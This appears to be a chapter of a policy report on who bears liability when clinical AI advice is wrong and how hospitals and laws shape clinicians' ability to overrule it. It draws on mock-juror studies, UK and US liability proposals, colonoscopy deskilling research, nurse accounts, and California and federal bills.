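When the radiologist overruled an AI that turned out to be right, support for the patient was about 17 percentage points higher in the bleed case, and 13 or 14 points higher in the cancer case, than when there was no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave him little protection unless participants knew how rarely it missed anything. An AI's recorded opinion can therefore hurt a doctor who rejects it more than it helps one who accepts it.

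The error rates matter because jurors learn from them what the radiologist knew. If half of a system's warnings are false, a careful radiologist will reject many of them, so rejecting one that proves right is weak evidence of carelessness. Participants took this into account for the brain bleed but much less for the cancer. A defence lawyer would want the jury to hear the error rate, but a hospital that never measured it could not supply it.

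Participants in both experiments each read a short written story. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most claims never reach a jury. In England, a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how an AI's opinion changes people's judgment than of how often doctors would lose in court.

Fear of a lawsuit may change doctors' decisions long before any trial. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish her for rejecting a warning will recall more patients, including many who are well. That might be justified for brain bleeds, where a missed case can kill, but the same fear would push her to recall more patients even where false alarms do more harm than missed cases.

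### Medical Protection and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce

Several professional bodies proposed in 2026 to change who pays. Medical Protection, which defends more than 300,000 doctors and other health professionals against claims and complaints, made the most detailed British proposal in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). It argues that patients may accuse a doctor of negligence for rejecting advice that proves right, and that a doctor who follows advice that proves wrong becomes the obvious target for a claim.

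The table by Price, Gerke and Cohen suggests that doctors are in less of a bind than this, at least where standard care is clear. Medical Protection's examples are invented, because claims about AI may take years to appear. In one, a 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system uses her blood tests to recommend a higher dose, her GP agrees, and a week later she needs surgery for a bleed in the gut. In the other, a radiologist, reassured by an AI system, reports that a chest X-ray shows nothing significant. Six months later the patient has incurable lung cancer, and a later review finds an abnormality on the first X-ray that should have prompted more tests.

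The doctors in both examples had a chance to catch the error. The GP could have considered the recent illness, which can change how the body responds to warfarin, and the radiologist had the X-ray in front of him. Medical Protection accepts that doctors keep some responsibility, but wants the developers to share it. British product liability law currently makes that difficult. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but probably does not treat standalone software as a product. Phillips notes that this is not entirely settled, and that the Act would cover AI built into a physical product such as a smart fridge.

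Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, as the European Union has done in its new Product Liability Directive. The directive covers software and its later updates, and lets courts presume a defect when a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove one. It prevents companies from excluding their liability by contract. EU members must apply it from December 2026, and Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland too, so a patient in Belfast could have a claim against a developer that a patient in Liverpool would not have.

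Strict liability would not help every patient harmed by wrong advice, because wrong advice does not prove that the software is defective. If a developer sells a system as 90% accurate and it is wrong about ten patients in 100, it has performed as promised. One of those ten patients might have no claim against the developer and would still have to show that the doctor was negligent. Strict liability would work best for systems that perform worse than people can reasonably expect, such as a dosing tool with a programming error.

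The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that the Ministry of Justice supports, thinks existing law can do more than Medical Protection suggests. It concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. The taskforce published this conclusion in a legal statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is not law, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

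Under the Bolam test, which comes from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the test still applies when she uses AI. It also concludes that NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care, which they keep even if they hand the work to somebody else. A trust that used AI to read scans could not avoid a claim by blaming the supplier, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide.

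The developer may also owe the patient a duty. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of software that misreads scans. The software's developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would harm patients and would be hard for radiologists to detect. This answers part of the objection to the argument from control, because the developer's responsibility grows as errors become harder for the doctor to catch. But the patient would have to prove what the developer knew, which is much harder than proving what a doctor wrote in the notes.

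### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association published three sets of proposals in the autumn of 2026, beginning on 13 October with a governance framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This resembles the argument from control but applies to everyone involved. In the clinic with 80 patients per shift, most of the accountability would fall on the managers who set the workload.

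Later that month, the AMA released a liability framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses require one party to a contract to cover the other's losses, so a hospital might have to reimburse a software company for damages a court ordered the company to pay. A law that made vendors liable would achieve little if they could pass the cost back to hospitals.

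Medical Economics quotes the association's earlier position, which was that physicians' liability for AI should be limited and follow "current legal approaches to medical liability". Its House of Delegates went further on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation. The association also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician when a defective product harms a patient. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that it is seeking both federal and state legislation.

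Three days later, the association and FSMB published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) describes them as lessons and priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. In its guidance, FSMB expects a doctor to defend a departure from AI advice if the patient is harmed, while the association wants the law to protect doctors who depart from it. A doctor might therefore be safe from a lawsuit but still have to justify her decision to her board.

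### Objections to shielding doctors

The main objection to protecting doctors who reject AI advice is that an injured patient might have nobody to claim compensation from. Suppose a law protects the physician in the sepsis case from liability for rejecting the warning, and the man turns out to have sepsis. The software was right, so it was not defective and the vendor owes nothing. If the law also protects the hospital from liability for its doctors' decisions, the man bears the cost of his injuries himself. Phillips adds that patients cannot choose the AI tools their doctors use, and that even a liable vendor may be insolvent or based in another country.

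Doctors who reject advice for good reasons should already win a negligence case, though they may spend years defending it. A law that protected only reasonable decisions would mainly save them that time and worry. If the law protected every rejection, it would also cover a doctor who dismissed a warning without reading it, and her patient would lose a claim that he has today.

Protecting doctors only when they reject advice would also give them a legal reason to reject it whenever they are unsure. In the example of 100 patients, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice in every disagreement would make ten fewer correct decisions than one who always followed it. The mock-juror results suggest the opposite pressure, to follow advice, since participants punished a radiologist for rejecting a correct warning. Some protection might correct for that, but courts could do so more precisely by letting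 jurors hear how often the system's warnings are false.

Medical Protection argues that clearer liability for developers would make AI safer by giving them a stronger reason to test and improve their products. By the same reasoning, doctors may check advice less carefully if they know that someone else will pay. Phillips therefore prefers negligence law, under which a court can examine what each party did, to strict liability for manufacturers alone. If a hospital bought a tool without testing it and the manufacturer exaggerated its accuracy, the court might make both pay. But nobody can yet predict what a court would decide.

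Developers might also change their products to avoid liability, which Chan (2026) calls "algorithmic defensive design" in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*. Developers decide both what the software recommends and what it records, and a court may later rely on that record. They could, for example, have the software add "consider sepsis" to every borderline case, so that the log always shows a warning the doctor failed to heed. In Chan's economic model, the best rule depends on what the record can show, and may be negligence, strict liability, protection for doctors who meet set conditions, or no liability.

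Chan also considers no-fault compensation, in which a fund pays injured patients regardless of who was careless. New Zealand has compensated people for many medical injuries this way for decades. A fund would let the man with sepsis recover his costs whether the physician, the software or nobody was at fault, and the physician could explain her decision to him without fearing that her words would lead to a lawsuit. But a fund does not by itself give hospitals and developers a reason to prevent further injuries, so medical boards and safety regulators would still have to investigate what went wrong.

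## How workplaces can weaken the authority to overrule

Boards and courts hold a doctor responsible for a decision partly because she could have overruled the advice. Her employer has a lot of influence over whether she could do so in practice. She needs time, information, skill and protection from reprisal to use her authority effectively. A hospital can withhold any of these while keeping its policy that clinicians make the decisions, and her signature will still be on the record.

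### Time and batch approval

Batch approval most directly limits the time a doctor has to check each recommendation. Software prepares recommendations for many patients, such as repeat prescriptions or responses to test results, and a doctor later approves them from a list. Suppose she has 30 minutes for a list of 60, or 30 seconds each. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking the whole list would take three hours, and she has time to check only ten. If six of the 60 recommendations are wrong and she picks her ten at random, she will on average find one error and approve the other five.

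In general, a doctor who has *T* minutes to review *N* recommendations, and needs *m* minutes to check each one, can check a fraction *T*/(*Nm*) of them. More accurate software makes fewer errors but does not change this fraction. Software that marks its uncertain answers could help more. If four of the six errors are among ten recommendations it marks as doubtful, she can find those four in the same half-hour, but she will still sign the two errors about which the software was confident.

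National Nurses United's *A.B. 2575* (2026) cites an extreme case that ProPublica reported in 2023. Over two months, doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. These doctors were checking bills rather than treating patients, but their review was a formality if the figures are right.

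Alerts can also use up the time clinicians need for judgment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He says hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert. This stops them from dismissing alerts unread, but Mitchell says it also takes nurses away from patients they already know to be in danger. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

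### Information and the nurses behind Sepsis Watch

A doctor also needs to know what the software has found and why it matters for her patient. At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, much of that information reached doctors through nurses. Duke built its sepsis warning system, Sepsis Watch, by training a deep learning model on 50,000 patient records. According to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the system replaced pop-up alerts that overworked staff had learned to ignore. From November 2018, its warnings went to rapid response nurses, who care for patients who suddenly get worse. The nurses reviewed the warnings and informed the emergency doctors, who decided whether to treat.

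In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins studied what this arrangement required of nurses, who had to call doctors with unrequested warnings about the doctors' own patients. Some doctors resented the calls. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* quotes a report that nurses timed their calls for when a doctor would be more receptive, and sometimes discussed several patients in one call to interrupt less often. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the nurses had to mend working relations with doctors that the new system had disrupted. The work was tiring and easy for the hospital to overlook.

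The doctors at Duke had the final say over treatment, but the nurses influenced when they heard a warning and how seriously they took it. A nurse who saves three warnings for one call may get the doctor's full attention, but she delays the first warning. A deep learning model gives no clinical reasons for its score, so the nurse also has to find facts in the chart that a doctor could accept or dispute. If a hospital copied the software but left out the nurses, its doctors would have the same formal authority but less information to guide their use of it. Elish and Watkins did not measure how often doctors rejected the warnings, so their study is better evidence of the nurses' work than of its effect on decisions.

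Other devices have given clinicians too little information. In 2023, UC Davis Health in California tried out the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that its alerts indicated a change in vital signs without giving specifics. Managers told nurses that it could help detect bleeding in the brain, but she pointed out that it did not measure early signs such as slurred speech. UC Davis Health eventually decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

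### Skill after months of working with AI

A doctor who has come to depend on software for a task may have no independent opinion to challenge it with. In colonoscopy, for example, AI marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctor has to notice any that it misses.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined whether doctors who use AI become worse at colonoscopy without it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The researchers suggest that doctors who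 get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

The fall of six percentage points is statistically significant, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had it, although that difference could be due to chance. AI usually raises detection, so the doctors may have become less careful even when using it, or these patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination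 hardly changed.

Later studies have been more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half its rooms. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high rates improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the system. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, perhaps because AI draws their attention to small, harmless growths. If so, a doctor needs to look beyond what the AI marks even if her skills have not declined.

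*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
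| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. But three of the less experienced doctors examined 25 or fewer patients in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest loss of skill.

The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last period, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Recovering the skill after stopping would not help a hospital that uses AI every day, because its doctors need independent judgment while using it. The evidence is too mixed to assume that AI erodes skill, but a hospital can check by scheduling some examinations without it and tracking what doctors find.

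### Protection from reprisal

A clinician may have the time, information and skill to disagree and still comply because she fears punishment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* recounts a case that Beebe described to the Wall Street Journal in June 2023. An alert told her that one of her cancer patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because it did not take his leukaemia into account. She said hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew his blood, although this could expose him to infection, and the test was negative for sepsis.

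UC Davis disputed her account. It said it recommended such protocols but did not require them, and would discipline a nurse for overriding an algorithm only if she did something "blatantly against standards of care". It also said a nurse who thought an alert made no sense should use her judgment and contact the doctor. Even if this was the official policy, a nurse who believes she will be punished for overriding an algorithm has little reason to test it.

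Asking a nurse to consult a doctor before she dismisses a sepsis alert can be sensible, because a missed case may be fatal, and one negative test does not make the blood draw a mistake. But by Beebe's account, she could follow the alert on her own and needed permission only to reject it. Under such a rule, a busy or unsure nurse will find it easier to follow the alert.

The Journal also cited a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States. AI had prompted 24% of them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. So about 16% of all respondents had faced such a prompt and could not reject it on their own authority. The union campaigns on this issue, and nurses with complaints may have been more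 likely to respond, so the figure may be too high for nurses in general.

A case that Scientific American reported in 2026 shows how a doctor's authority can depend on a nurse's willingness to object. Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse, was helping out in the emergency department when the hospital's system flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter and warned that her failing kidneys might not cope with the extra fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

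This is Hart's account, and nobody can know how the fluids would have affected the woman. The hospital declined to discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not replace it. The doctor had the final say but used it only because they overheard Hart refuse an order. If Hart had obeyed, the woman would have received the fluids before any doctor weighed the alert against her kidney disease.

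In its 2026 fact sheet, National Nurses United argues that nurses may fear discipline, performance penalties or a heavier workload if they depart from automated advice. The union wrote the fact sheet to support a California bill that would prohibit such retaliation, and cites no individual cases. KFF Health News' *California Weekly Roundup* (2026) summarises a July report in which Kaiser's call-centre nurses said that surveillance tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. Kaiser had said earlier in the year that decisions remain with its care teams. Both statements could be true, since a nurse may be free to overrule the software but lack the time to do so.

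### nH Predict and the 1% goal

The best-known dispute over pressure to follow an algorithm concerns UnitedHealth Group, an insurer that sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of the federal health insurance for older Americans. Its nH Predict software estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and gives a target discharge date. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide".

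If STAT's report is accurate, the 1% goal left staff almost no room for judgment. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so one extra day would miss the goal. Managers may instead have applied the goal to an average. A worker with 50 such patients would then have ten extra days to divide among them, and giving one patient more would mean keeping others closer to the estimate. The patient's own doctor could still recommend a longer stay, but the patient might have to pay for it.

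Patients' families and estates sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), the plaintiffs allege that the model has a 90% error rate, and that UnitedHealth knew this but set targets to limit how far employees could deviate from its predictions. The 90% figure is based on denials that were reversed on appeal. Few patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to, so even an accurate count of reversals would not show how often the model is wrong overall.

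No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in contracts. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* explains that these claims depend on whether UnitedHealth honoured its obligations to its members. The case could therefore end without a ruling on how accurate nH Predict is. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports.

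The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in September 2026. On 1 September, the court in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a "filed-rate" defence, which broadly prevents courts from awarding damages that would alter a price regulators have approved. The plaintiffs had objected that the request came more than a year late. The court also gave them until 14 October to disclose their experts. UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days after the hearing.

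### Counting overrides

Employers can use records of overrides to improve a tool as well as to discipline staff. Duke monitors how Sepsis Watch performs and how staff use it to keep improving the system. A hospital might notice that doctors reject sepsis warnings far more often for dialysis patients than for other patients. It would see this pattern only if doctors recorded their disagreement honestly. If reviewers agreed with the doctors, the developers could look for the cause and correct the model.

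Doctors have less reason to record their overrides honestly if managers use those records to judge them. EY's *What does AI in healthcare mean for clinical judgement and expertise?* warns that tools designed to guide clinicians may also record when clinicians deviate from that guidance, which could turn them into "quantified workers" whom their employers continuously evaluate.

A limit on overrides does the most damage. Suppose a doctor receives 200 recommendations a month, 30 of them wrong, and her hospital expects her to override no more than 10%. Even if she recognises every error, she can reject only 20 and has to follow ten she knows are wrong. Her managers would see her override rate fall from 15% to 10% and might conclude that the software had improved. The developers would not hear about the other ten errors. Doctors might also learn to accept a recommendation and quietly change the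 order an hour later, which would protect the patient but make the record useless.

A hospital could avoid this by removing doctors' names from the override records it gives developers. But it also needs to identify any doctor who dismisses every warning unread, and it can't do that with anonymous records. Managers could instead ask other clinicians to review a sample of each doctor's cases and judge the decisions rather than count them. The sample should include recommendations the doctor accepted, because if doctors have to answer only for the ones they reject, agreeing with the software is their safest choice.

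## Laws that protect the clinician's judgment

Managers can change a hospital's policy on overrides whenever they like, so nurses' unions have asked lawmakers to protect clinicians' judgment by law. Lawmakers have tried three approaches. They can require institutions to preserve that judgment, give each clinician the right to override the software, or require that clinicians be able to check the basis of the software's advice. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill that puts a duty on institutions and vetoed one that would have protected individual clinicians from punishment.

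These laws would treat the sepsis case very differently. Suppose the treating physician rejects the software's advice and withholds antibiotics until ten o'clock, and her managers want to discipline her for it. They also want to discipline a nurse on the same ward who thought the warning was wrong and declined to draw the blood the hospital's protocol required.

### California's duty on hospitals

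AB 1979, which Newsom signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices must take "reasonable steps" to preserve a licensed professional's ability to exercise independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. The law covers AI systems whose predictions or recommendations help clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, including models like TREWS that produce sepsis warnings. It excludes appointment booking, reminders, payments, and paperwork that needs no professional judgment.

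AB 1979 also bans these institutions from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which draws on reporting by the Mercury News, gives prescribing drugs and ordering tests as examples. The software could therefore recommend antibiotics for the man with heart failure but could not order them. A hospital also may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in licensed work, for example by having an assistant follow on-screen instructions in place of a nurse.

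Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The California Nurses Association's *Keep Health Care In Human Hands* (2026) describes the original version, the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes the April version, and CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) describes the final version.

| Version | Main duty on hospitals and clinics |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Do not use AI for work that requires a licensed professional's clinical judgment |
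| April 2026 | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional exercises independent judgment when approving a decision based on it |
| Final | Take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgment |

Suppose a tired physician accepts the sepsis recommendation in five seconds without opening the man's chart. Under the April version, the hospital would have breached its duty, because she relied on the software alone and exercised no judgment. Under the final version, the hospital would probably have complied if she had the time and means to think for herself. AB 1979 requires only that the clinician be able to make the decision, although Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises it as "The Clinician Makes the Final Call".

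The California Hospital Association reasonably objected to the stricter wording. It argued that a duty to "ensure" independent judgment was unenforceable because it fell on the hospital, while only the clinician controls whether she uses her judgment. It also complained that the definitions would cover almost everything, from a pop-up alert in Epic's record system to a discharge summary written by software. However, a hospital controls how many patients each doctor sees and how easily she can dismiss an alert. A regulator could treat adequate time as one of the "reasonable steps", though the law does not define them.

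The amendments led some of the bill's opponents to drop their opposition. The hospital association's *Bill Tracker* lists its final position as neutral. According to World Journal, the California Medical Association, which represents 50,000 physicians, had opposed earlier versions as too broad a ban on AI but also ended up neutral. But in August, the Medical Board of California still listed the technology company Epic and the trade group TechNet as opponents, though it warned that its list might be out of date. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that opponents thought the definition of AI could cover tools that were already regulated and widely used. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) says they also complained that the bill did not distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one.

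The evidence offered for the bill supports the April version better than the final one. The bill's author, Assembly Member Mia Bonta, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians could use their own judgment, but their diagnostic accuracy still fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model. Bonta concluded that keeping a human involved is "not a panacea".

AB 1979 would help the physician in the sepsis case if her hospital required antibiotics after every alert, or gave her no way to dismiss one. It is less clear whether it would protect her from discipline. She could argue that a hospital that punishes reasonable overrides fails to preserve clinicians' ability to make them, but she would need an agency to take up her case. The July version set out penalties for hospitals and clinics. In Sheppard's account of the final law, the Medical Board or its osteopathic counterpart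 handles violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek injunctions when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Other legal remedies remain available, but neither law firm describes a claim a clinician could bring against her employer under AB 1979.

The nurse's legal position is harder to predict. Suppose her hospital lets her follow a sepsis alert on her own but requires a doctor's approval to reject it. The hospital would say that this preserves the judgment of a licensed professional, the doctor. The nurse would reply that she is also a licensed professional and that deciding whether to question an alert is within her scope of practice. The law's wording could support either argument.

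Nobody has yet shown that AB 1979 will stop anything hospitals now do. World Journal reports that spokespeople for Bonta and the nurses' association gave no examples of existing uses it would prohibit. A July 2026 complaint against Kaiser Permanente might provide a test. The National Union of Healthcare Workers alleged that an algorithm, unsupervised by a licensed clinician, recommended levels of care for people seeking mental health treatment. Kaiser says that its clinicians make care decisions. If regulators considered a similar complaint under the new law, they would have to decide whether choosing a level of care requires a licence.

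### The vetoed protection from retaliation

Unions also wanted a protection that individual clinicians could use. The Source on Healthcare's *AB 858* describes an earlier California bill that would have let any worker providing direct patient care override health technology. AB 2575, by Assembly Member Liz Ortega, took up the idea in 2026 and added a way to complain, and it would have covered nurses as well as physicians.

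The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the software's output. A worker who suspected retaliation could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. A hospital therefore could not punish the physician merely for overriding or following the sepsis warning. She still had to meet the standard of care and stay within her scope of practice.

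The bill would also have changed what a software company could argue in court. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that somebody else's later act was a "superseding cause", meaning it broke the link between the defendant's mistake and the injury. AB 2575 would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software from making that argument about a clinician's failure to override it. The June version would still have let them argue that the clinician shared the fault. If a jury found a faulty sepsis system 60% to blame for a patient's injury and the doctor who followed it 40% to blame, the bill would not have changed those shares. It would only have stopped the developer from arguing that its share should be zero because the doctor could have rejected the advice.

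National Nurses United argued that clinicians needed to be able to override unsafe outputs without fear, and that developers and hospitals should not easily evade accountability. The bill's limits on blaming clinicians address the concern about moral crumple zones more directly than AB 1979 does.

Hospitals, physicians' groups, health plans and life science companies jointly opposed AB 2575. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), they argued that the bill would give health workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review. They said a hospital could face liability for correcting a clinician's error through discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine a doctor's work. They also complained about the paperwork needed to disclose how each system works, but the summary of the final version in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) no longer includes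 that requirement.

The June text kept the standard of care and protected workers only from retaliation based solely on an override, so the claim about unrestrained authority goes too far. If the nurse declined the blood draw without looking at the patient, the hospital could discipline her for failing to assess him. But it might then have to defend that decision before the Labor Commissioner, and the prospect could make managers slow to act against someone dangerous. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences reports that members of one of its committees raised a similar concern in the spring, that the bill might shield employees from professional accountability and place it all on the employer. After that discussion, amendments limited the protection to retaliation based "solely" on an override or on reliance, and confirmed that workers still had to meet the standard of care.

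According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

Both reasons have some merit. Employers rarely discipline someone for only one reason. If the hospital said it suspended the nurse both for declining the blood draw and for writing up her notes twenty minutes late, she would have to show that the late notes played no part. Honest employers would have trouble too, because it is hard to separate a decision to override from the quality of that decision. To tell retaliation from proper discipline, the Commissioner would often need to know whether declining the test was acceptable care. The legislature could address this by having the Commissioner ask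 the nursing or medical board for an opinion. Neither reason applies to the part of the bill about developers' liability, which courts would have handled.

Another bill that Newsom signed that day may give clinicians a little of the protection that AB 2575 would have provided. From July 2027, SB 947 will prevent employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based on software output alone. If the hospital's software gave the physician a score showing that she often overrode it, a manager would have to corroborate the score with other evidence, such as a review of her work, before disciplining her. SB 947 does not protect the override itself, so a manager who reviewed her cases and disapproved of them could still discipline her.

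### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, goes further than AB 2575. It defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output of a clinical decision support system, whether that system is based on clinical guidelines or learns from data, so a simple rule-based alert counts. The physician who waits until ten o'clock has overridden advice to give antibiotics immediately, even if she gives them later. A doctor who never opened the warning may not have made a decision, so it is unclear whether the bill would protect her.

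The bill would require employers to let professionals promptly override a system's output whenever they judge it appropriate for the patient. Employers would also have to train staff in how and when to override each system, and set up a committee on the software with at least as many non-managers as managers. The bill covers doctors who have admitting privileges at a hospital but are not its employees, and clinicians who make coverage decisions for health insurers.

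The bill would bar employers from punishing a professional for an override that met these conditions, including by dismissal, a worse schedule, a lost promotion or a poor performance review. Workers could sue the employer or complain to the Department of Labor, which could fine the employer up to $76,987 for a violation and ten times as much for repeated ones.

These rules avoid one of the problems that Newsom found in AB 2575. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burdens of proof from a federal law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The nurse would have to show only that her override contributed to the suspension. The hospital would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have suspended her anyway, for example because of the late notes. Complaints would also take less medical expertise to decide, because the protection depends on what the professional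 judged appropriate at the time and not on whether she was right. But this strengthens the hospitals' objection, because a doctor with sincere but poor judgment could keep overriding good advice, and her hospital would have to find some other ground for acting.

The bill would bar employers from sharing "override data" about a named professional, or about a group small enough for its members to be identified. The term covers any record of whether professionals followed or departed from the software's outputs, including hidden log data. Employers could still examine how well the software performs, and staff could report outputs that need frequent overriding. The bill does not specify whether "sharing" includes a department head reading her own doctors' records, so it is unclear whether a hospital could still use them to find a doctor who dismisses every warning unread.

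The limits on sharing do not apply when the employer explains a decision to the patient, or in legal actions over malpractice, negligence or violations of law. Unlike a law that shields doctors from lawsuits, the bill still lets patients sue a professional for malpractice or negligence over care she provided by overriding the software. If the man has sepsis, his lawyer could obtain the log showing that the physician rejected the warning, and the hospital might have to pay for her negligence, although it could not demote her for the override. A doctor who mainly fears being sued would therefore gain little from the bill, and the mock-juror experiments suggest that the log could hurt her in court.

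The bill does not appear to have become law. In November 2026, the American Medical Association was still asking for federal legislation to protect physicians who reject AI advice. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Software that a clinician can check

A right to reject advice is of limited use to someone who cannot tell what the advice is based on. American law encourages developers to address this by sparing some software from regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software escapes the Food and Drug Administration's device rules if it meets four conditions:

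1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

Under the independent-review condition, a developer can still sell a system whose calculations nobody can follow, but must then meet the FDA's requirements for device makers. The doctor's review therefore partly substitutes for the regulator's.

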